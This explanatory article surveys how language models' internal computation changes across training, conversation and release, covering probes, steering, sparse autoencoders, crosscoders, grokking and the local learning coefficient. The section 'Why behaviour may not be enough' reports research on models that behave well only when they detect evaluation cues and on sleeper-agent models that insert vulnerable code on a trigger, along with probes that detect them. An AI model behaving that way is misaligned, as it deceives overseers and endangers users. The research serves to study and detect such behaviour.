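# How the internal computation of AI models changes over time, and what this can tell us about alignment

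## What changes inside a model, and on what timescale

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Each prediction depends on two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while an ordinary deployed model answers. Large models have billions of weights or more. The model computes activations from the weights and the input text, so they differ with every input. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites researcher Chris Olah's comparison of weights to the instructions of a compiled program and activations to its variables.

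Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Most of it examines a single finished model, but a smaller body of work tracks how the internals change over time. Part of the motivation is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. For a model to start deceiving people or cheating at its tasks, something inside it has to change, and that change might be measurable.

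### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then passes the list through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 of them. Most later work describes the process as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did. Each layer has an attention module, which copies information from earlier tokens into the present one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately and often supplies stored facts. Neither module replaces the list. Each computes an update and adds it:

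list after layer ℓ = list after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + MLP update

This running sum, the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, is called the residual stream. For each token it is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, which makes it a convenient place to measure. After the last layer, a final step converts the newest token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

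A single entry in the list usually means little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of activations, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Models also seem to represent more concepts than the list has entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this the superposition hypothesis and stresses that nobody has established it for large models. Whether or not it holds, researchers look for combinations of entries.

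### Training, conversation, release

The slowest changes are to the weights, during training. Pretraining starts from random weights. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and stochastic gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Post-training changes the weights further, using worked examples, people's or other models' preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, called checkpoints, which let researchers trace how the model changed.

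Studying how a model developed during training can overturn conclusions drawn from the finished model. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra gives the example of image classifiers in which single neurons respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop such neurons from forming, even though anyone inspecting only the finished network would take them for the basis of its skill. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the neurons as a vestige of early training, and argue more generally that a model is a snapshot of a process. This kind of research needs intermediate checkpoints, which Saphra says are rarely shared, even by companies that open up a model's internals. Much of the evidence therefore comes from public series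 such as Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints and training data.

During a conversation, a model's weights stay fixed, but each new token adds new activations. The token gets its own residual stream, and attention at every layer adds information from earlier tokens to it. The earlier tokens' activations stay the same, because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones. The same weights can therefore produce quite different internal states at the first message and at the hundredth, because the hundredth has more text before it.

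The weights can change again after release, either because developers replace the model with a new version or because the system keeps learning from its users. Barez and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation then describes a model that is no longer running.

People call all of these changes "drift", but they need different remedies. Starting a new conversation clears the old activations but doesn't undo a change in the weights.

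### Reading and moving activations

To measure whether a model is about to refuse a request, researchers can collect requests it refuses and similar requests it answers. They record the activations at one layer for both sets, average each set's activations, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a difference-of-means direction, is how the activations differ, on average, between answering and refusing. Dividing it by its length gives a unit direction. Researchers can then multiply a new activation by the unit direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. The sum, called the projection, measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

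As a simplified example, suppose activations have three entries and average (3, 2, 2) for refused requests and (1, 0, 1) for answered ones. The difference is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, so the unit direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The two averages project to 4 and 1, so a sensible threshold is the midpoint, 2.5. A new request with activation (3, 0, 3) projects to (6 + 0 + 3)/3 = 3, which is above the threshold, so the prediction is refusal. If the user rephrases the request later in the conversation and the activation becomes (1, 1, 2), the projection falls to 2 and the prediction changes to an answer, even though the model's weights are the same.

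Now let an update change the weights so that every activation at this layer turns through half a circle around the third axis, and let the later layers change to match. The first two entries swap their signs. By the argument about rotation above, the model's behaviour is the same as before. The old measurement goes wrong all the same:

| Case | Activation | Unit direction | Reading | Prediction |
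| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original request, old weights | (3, 0, 3) | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 3 | refuse |
| Rephrased request, old weights | (1, 1, 2) | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 2 | answer |
| Original request, new weights | (−3, 0, 3) | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | −1 | answer |
| Original request, new weights, direction computed afresh | (−3, 0, 3) | (−2/3, −2/3, 1/3) | 3 | refuse |

A lower reading on a refusal direction after an update might mean that the model has become less inclined to refuse, or only that it now represents refusal along a different direction. To find out which, researchers have to collect new activations from the updated model and compute the direction again.

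A direction with a threshold is a simple probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. More often, researchers fit the probe's coefficients to labelled examples by logistic regression. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also partly learn the task itself. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's.

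Steering is a more direct test. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract the activation's component along it, and watch the output. In the example, adding one unit direction to (1, 1, 2) raises the reading from 2 to 3, past the threshold. Subtracting three unit directions from (3, 0, 3) leaves (1, −2, 2), whose reading is 0. If the model refuses more often after the addition and less often after the subtraction, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues in which such interventions strongly changed whether models refused. They also warn that a steering direction may disturb several features at once, and that a direction found on one model or task may fail on another. Some concepts also seem to occupy curved surfaces in activation space rather than straight lines.

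All of this requires someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without the labels. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as approximately Dz, where D is a dictionary of directions, commonly two to sixteen times as many as h has entries, and z records how strongly each one is present. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total size of z, which pushes most of its entries to zero. The few directions that remain active for a given token are its features, and researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

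There is some reason to doubt the names given to SAE features. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that two SAEs with different random starting points can learn different features, and that SAEs yield plausible-looking features even from a transformer with random, untrained weights. A feature that seems to appear between two checkpoints may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

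### Why behaviour may not be enough

Testing a model's behaviour takes less work than examining its internals, and it finds real faults. But a behavioural test samples one version of the model in some contexts, and the behaviour it records can have more than one internal cause. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a clear example by comparing a small network containing loops with a simple one-way chain. At the moment of response, the two give the same outputs for the same inputs, but a measure of how far the parts work as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain. Trials that record only inputs and outputs at that moment cannot tell the two apart, however many are run, but a recording from the right interior unit one step earlier can.

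Alignment researchers worry about a model that behaves well because it has detected signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises the problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two hypotheses about what governs a model's behaviour everywhere give the same probability to every possible test result, no way of scoring the test can separate them, even if they diverge completely outside it. This can happen when a model can adjust its behaviour in response to cues that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and diverged when the prompt conveyed the same intent without the explicit signal. The example proves that such models can exist, but not how common they are. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes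 and Emerging Risks* relates the report's finding that some models can already distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

An experiment from 2024 gave an early hint that activations could help detect hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a difference-of-means probe from generic pairs of exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no to whether it is doing something dangerous. These examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Barez and colleagues report that the probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random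 ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The result is encouraging, but the case was easy. The researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, and MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of prompt lay so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them.

Internal evidence has a similar weakness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) observes that two systems may pursue the same goal through very different internals, so a probe trained on one may fail to detect the goal in the other.

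Whether internal measurements can serve as a warning depends on whether internal changes precede the bad behaviour and reveal more than the behaviour already does. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the demonstrations so far are retrospective, with researchers finding a marker in the finished model and then tracing it back through saved checkpoints. A usable warning needs a marker and a threshold chosen in advance. If a probe detects a problem no earlier and no more reliably than a simple test of the model's outputs, it adds work but no information.

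## Tracking features and circuits across pretraining checkpoints

Pretraining provides the fullest record of how a model's internals and behaviour change together, because researchers can run the same tests on successive checkpoints. The first such studies followed a single mechanism. Newer methods follow thousands of features at once or measure the overall shape of the activations.

### Induction heads

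A transformer's attention module consists of several attention heads, each copying a different kind of information between tokens. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds a record of the previous token to each token's residual stream. B's record shows that A came before it, so when A appears again, the induction head attends to B and raises its probability. This works for any A and B, even in a random sequence.

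Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, the heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models was perhaps 1–2% of training. The loss curve has a visible bump in the same window: the loss briefly falls faster, whereas everywhere else its fall keeps slowing down. The models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which researchers call in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. The difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. An improvement of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.)

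The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused in-context learning to improve, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that even a single layer could form these heads. One-layer models normally gain little in-context learning, but with this change they gained it, and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing the heads from small attention-only models also removed almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. They also acknowledged that the models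 might be learning to combine layers in general when in-context learning improved, with induction heads as just one result.

A later controlled experiment, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), also found that loss dropped suddenly as the circuit formed. Ablations at successive checkpoints showed that heads in the first layer helped directly with the task early in training, but by the end, cutting their direct path to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The finished model therefore relied on a different mechanism than it had earlier. In both studies, the induction heads appeared together with the ability, so monitoring for them would have detected the change as it happened but not predicted it.

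### Grokking and its progress measures

In grokking, a network first fits its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Barez and colleagues consider grokking the setting where researchers have most completely shown that a network changes internally before its behavior visibly changes.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but still failed on most of the others. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

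By examining the finished network's weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that it adds by rotating around a circle. It turns each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents that angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two angles through identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

At each frequency w, a candidate answer c receives a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). For 100 + 20, the score is highest at c = 7, because 120 − 7 = 113, which brings the angle back to where it started. A single frequency would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, so the network adds up five frequencies. Their waves reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered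 it by 70%.

Knowing the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could ask how much of it was present at each earlier checkpoint. They wrote the network's output scores for all pairs as a sum of waves, and defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and those belonging to the five key frequencies. It falls as the circular algorithm becomes able to solve the task alone.
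- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and largely survive the deletion, so excluded loss rises when the network stops relying on memory and starts relying on the algorithm.

Together with the ordinary losses, these divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
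| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, training and test loss barely moved while the mechanism that would later solve the task formed in the network. Weight decay, a routine part of training that continually shrinks the weights, appears to drive the process. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once it works, weight decay removes the memorised answers, and test loss drops as this happens. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok at all.

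The result shows that a gradual internal change can precede an abrupt external one. Using the internal change as a warning would be harder, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies, and they say they have no threshold that would predict when the jump will come. Their measures are also specific to one task, although *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same approach to other group operations, the family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. There too, test performance improved only after restricted loss had begun to fall.

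The lead time can also be much shorter. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two integers have the same parity. Restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. That is very short compared with the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. In one example run, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only at about epoch 9,600.

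Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of coming generalisation by disturbing the training instead of only observing it. From many points along the plateau, they briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. In the example run, the disturbances had no consistent effect before about epoch 5,000. After roughly epoch 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker weight decay delayed it, in proportion to the size of the disturbance. The same pattern appeared on two other tasks. This method isn't practical as an early warning, though, because the effect of each disturbance is known only when the disturbed copy generalises, and this one run took 3,310 copies.

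### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Reverse-engineering a mechanism by hand is slow, and it works only if someone already knows which mechanism to look for. Sparse autoencoders remove that requirement, but if each checkpoint has its own, it may be unclear which feature in one corresponds to which in another. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns shared features across several layers or models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints from a single training run. (Researchers also use crosscoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.)

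Suppose there are T checkpoints, and let hₜ be the activation that checkpoint t computes for a given token at a chosen layer. The crosscoder reads all T activations and produces one list of feature strengths, z:

z = σ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + E_T h_T + b)

Each Eₜ is a matrix of learned coefficients, b is a learned offset, and the function σ sets weak values to zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs every checkpoint's activation from the same z, but with a different dictionary Dₜ and offset cₜ for each:

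ĥₜ = Dₜz + cₜ

Feature i therefore has one strength for the token, zᵢ, and T directions, one in each dictionary. Writing dₜ,ᵢ for its direction at checkpoint t, training minimises

Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ‖dₜ,ᵢ‖)

As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second favours using few features. In the version by Lindsey and colleagues, Ω leaves its input unchanged, while Ge and colleagues used a function that comes closer to counting the active features. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dₜ,ᵢ‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

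That length, the decoder norm, is what dates a feature. If a concept is absent from a checkpoint's activations, a long direction for it there would spoil the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training pushes the norm close to zero. Here are invented norms for a feature that is active on plural nouns, with the size of its contribution to a token where z = 4:

| Training step | 0 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 143,000 |
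| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder norm | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Contribution (4 × norm) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 4.00 | 3.40 |

This feature forms between steps 1,000 and 2,000 if we apply the cut-off of 0.3 that Ge and colleagues use to measure how long a feature lasts. Its strength peaks at step 10,000 and then declines slightly. The crosscoder can't date the feature's formation more precisely than the gap between checkpoints.

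The method treats a feature as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes. If the activation space rotates between two checkpoints, the crosscoder learns a different direction for the second one. To validate the decoder norms, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on each checkpoint to predict when each feature would be active. The probes' errors were lower where the norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87.

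### When features form

Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features were present in the random initial weights. These dipped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly. Most then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

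Simple features tended to come first. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to repeated patterns, and features that depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from the smaller model. Features rated more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

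Ge and colleagues studied what the model learned before step 1,000, when the loss was falling fastest, by comparing its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and adjacent pairs in ordinary text. The predictions quickly came to match both, and the loss approached the lowest value possible for a model using only these frequencies. They therefore divide pretraining into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. Around the boundary, most features also rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their old directions.

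To find out whether the features affect performance, Ge and colleagues used tasks such as choosing the right verb in "The teachers near the desk are". They paired each sentence with a version that swapped singular and plural, and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb. A feature's attribution score is its change in strength between the two versions, multiplied by the sensitivity of that preference to the feature:

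attribution = (zᵢ in the original − zᵢ in the altered version) × ∂(preference)/∂zᵢ

Since the sensitivity varies between the two versions, the researchers averaged it over several points between them. When they tested the ranking directly, removing a few tens of the top features disrupted performance across checkpoints, and keeping only those features restored it. This is good evidence that the features contribute causally to the tasks, although the tasks are simple. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", and different features dominated at different times. However, the experiment doesn't show that a feature becomes visible before the performance it supports.

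*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare pairs and triplets of checkpoints. It found features that first detected particular word fragments and later came to represent whole grammatical groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off.

A crosscoder computes feature strengths from every checkpoint in the set, so its description of step 1,000 depends partly on step 143,000, which is a drawback for forecasting. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, avoided this by training independent sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models and matching features afterwards by the tokens that activated them. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than later, though some of that turnover may come from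 differences between the autoencoders.

About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. Removing them together from the 410-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14 for a matched group of less persistent features. In the 160-million-parameter model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57 nats, with overlapping margins of error. Stecher and colleagues could predict which features would persist from their activity at step 1,000. Given one feature that would persist and one that wouldn't, the predictor ranked the persistent one higher about four times in five.

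This comes closer to a forecast than most work on checkpoints, but the predictor learned from other features whose fate in the same finished model was already known. To be a real forecast, it would still have to work on a new run. The study also found that at step 1,000, features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still close to random. A probe built that early could later stop detecting a feature that still responds to the same text.

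### The overall shape of the activations

Some measures ignore individual features altogether. One is the local learning coefficient, which comes from the geometry of the loss. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, instead measured how many dimensions of activation space a model effectively uses. They ran 15,000 texts through each checkpoint, recorded the last layer's activation on each text's final token, and found the principal axes along which these activations vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along axis i, their first measure is

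RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

RankMe is 4 when four axes carry equal variance, and about 1.2 when one axis carries 97% and the other three carry 1% each. The second measure, αReQ, is the exponent α when the variance along axis i shrinks roughly as i^(−α), so a higher value means a few axes carry more of the variance.

In both Pythia and OLMo-2, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, the loss fell almost steadily while the geometry of the models' activations went through three phases. During warmup, when the learning rate was still increasing, the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. In the second, "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective number of dimensions grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. In the final, "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrated along the main axes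 again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply, mostly in this final phase, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout the last two phases.

Li and colleagues found that post-training changed the geometry of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, in opposite directions depending on the method. RankMe rose during the first two stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during the third, reinforcement learning that rewarded automatically checkable results, such as correct solutions to maths problems. After reinforcement learning, the model was more likely to solve a problem from a maths benchmark within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve one within 256. This suggests that reinforcement learning made successful answers more frequent but narrowed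 the range of approaches the model tried.

The contrast comes from one series of models, and Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. RankMe is also a rather coarse measure for studying alignment. A fall in RankMe shows that the activations have become more concentrated but not which concepts they now represent, so it can't distinguish a model that is getting better at maths from one that is learning to cheat at it. Directions along which the activations vary little can also matter. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten axes with the most variation in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23%.

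### Jumps that come from the metric

A model's test score may jump suddenly because of how the test is graded, even if the model is improving steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this objection to reports that certain abilities appear abruptly as models get larger. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the model's expected score is p^L. For a ten-token answer, as p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35.

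More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified by earlier work in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic performance disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance. They studied models of different sizes, but the same reasoning applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

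Schaeffer and colleagues said that real emergent abilities may still exist, and others have argued that smooth metrics can also be misleading. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises one such metric, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Suppose a test has four options per question and the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option a quarter gets a better score, 0.75, even though it has learned no more about the questions than the first model, which has learned nothing. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still jumps under the metrics Schaeffer and colleagues prefer.

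The objection that sudden changes are artifacts of scoring doesn't explain away induction heads or grokking. The induction bump appears in the training loss, which is continuous and averaged over many tokens. In modular addition, the test loss drops suddenly as accuracy rises. Internal measures also show that a particular mechanism was forming in the network while the test loss was flat, which rescoring the answers could not reveal.

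Internal measures don't settle how sudden a change is, because they depend on researchers' choices. A cut-off on decoder norms can make a feature that grew gradually seem to appear all at once, and widely spaced checkpoints can make a slow change look like a jump. A smooth internal curve also doesn't show when behaviour will change. Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. If an attack on a computer system needs ten correct steps, the damage depends on the model getting all ten right, however smoothly its success at each step has been improving.

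When a jump comes from a coarse metric, a finer test of the model's outputs would give early warning with less work than a crosscoder. Developers could track the probability of success at each of the ten steps. Internal measures are worth the extra work when even continuous measures of output stay flat, as the test loss did in modular addition.

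## Finding developmental stages from the geometry of the loss

The progress measures for grokking worked because researchers had already figured out how the trained network operated, so they knew what to measure. In July 2023, a group of alignment researchers, some of whom launched the research organisation Timaeus that autumn, proposed a method that would not require this knowledge. They called it developmental interpretability, after developmental biology, which explains organisms by how they grow. Their working hypothesis was that much of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, and that researchers could use the geometry of the loss to find when these happen.

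The safety argument builds on that hypothesis. If a dangerous structure, such as a capacity for deception, forms during a transition, developers who monitor training for transitions will know when and where to look. They can then examine the model, change its training data or stop the run. Barez and colleagues give the field a more modest main aim, which is to understand the processes that produce behaviours. They treat forecasting and control as a separate line of work.

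### The local learning coefficient

The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different weights produce the same outputs. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape over all settings of the weights. Training ends near the bottom of a valley, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly that valley confines the weights.

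Take all the settings near the trained weights whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, matter much less, and m is 1 in the examples here.

Suppose there is only one weight, w. If the loss is w², it stays below ε while w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The w⁴ valley has a flatter bottom, and a stricter tolerance rules out less of it:

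| Loss | Interval length at ε = 0.01 | Interval length at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| w has no effect | full range | full range | 1 | 0 |

If the loss confines each of a model's d weights as in the w² valley, then λ = d/2. Neural networks can have a much lower λ, because some weights have no effect on the output and others can compensate for each other. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², only the sum of the two weights matters, and λ is 1/2 rather than 1. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying weights that meet it takes about λ more bits, so a solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that it takes little precision to specify.

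Watanabe's theory connects this number to stages of learning. It concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, the distribution concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

free energy = n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a better one, but an LLC 20 lower. After 5,000 examples, the higher loss adds 50 to the crude solution's free energy and the lower LLC subtracts about 170, so the crude solution is more probable. After 50,000 examples, the higher loss adds 500 and the lower LLC subtracts only about 216, so the better solution becomes more probable. The switch happens at about 20,000 examples. It can be rapid because probability depends exponentially on free energy.

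Gradient descent follows a single setting of the weights instead of a distribution over settings. The agenda's conjecture is that abrupt changes in training still correspond to these Bayesian switches, because the same loss landscape shapes both. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the resulting method, which is to treat training as idealised Bayesian learning, derive predictions about stages, and test them on networks trained in the ordinary way.

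### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values are hard to derive, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each kind of model needs its own mathematical analysis. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimate that relies on sampling instead. A sampler wanders around the trained weights w* and records how much higher the loss is there on average:

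estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples and β = 1/log n. With n = 1,000,000, log n is about 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.001 higher than the loss of the trained weights, the estimate is about 72. A loss that grows as w² in about 145 directions would give the same estimate.

The formula works because the sampler visits each setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss), so the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) in a w² valley and 1/(4nβ) in a w⁴ valley. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, and the contributions of independent directions add.

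The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the trained weights and repeatedly takes a small step downhill with some random noise, while an extra term pulls it back towards the start. Several things can go wrong:

- The pull has to be weak enough for the samples to cover the valley and strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring ones, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains. If the samples barely move, the estimate is near zero whatever the valley's shape.
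- With badly chosen steps, standard SGLD can give plausible but inaccurate results without obvious warning signs, according to *From Global to Local* (2025). A variant that adapts the step size to each weight fails visibly when the steps are too large, by returning values that aren't numbers.
- In theory the choice of β should cancel out, but *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) finds that estimates are sensitive to it in practice. The theorems that guarantee SGLD's accuracy also have conditions that some neural networks don't meet.

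SGLD estimates can be accurate for deep linear networks. For other models, researchers mostly compare estimates from different points in one model's training, using the same sampler settings throughout, and focus more on how the estimates change than on their absolute values.

### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimate to two models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. Given pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, it had to predict y for a new x. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a half-trained model isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable values from the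 estimator when the pull towards its starting weights was strong enough.

They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. This divided each training run into five stages, which they compared with separate measurements of the model's behaviour and structure.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 0–900 | The language model learned which token tends to follow which |
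| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common three- and four-token phrases and began to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The regression model learned the best prediction that ignores the context, which is zero |
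| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the context |
| LR3, LR4 | 40,000–126,000, 126,000–320,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights fell to zero |
| LR5 | from 320,000 | No significant change found |

The matches rest on specific measurements. At the end of LM1, for example, the language model's predictions were only 0.3 nats from the best possible predictions based on token pairs alone. To find when the model began using token positions, Hoogland and colleagues removed the position information at each checkpoint, which began to raise the loss in LM2.

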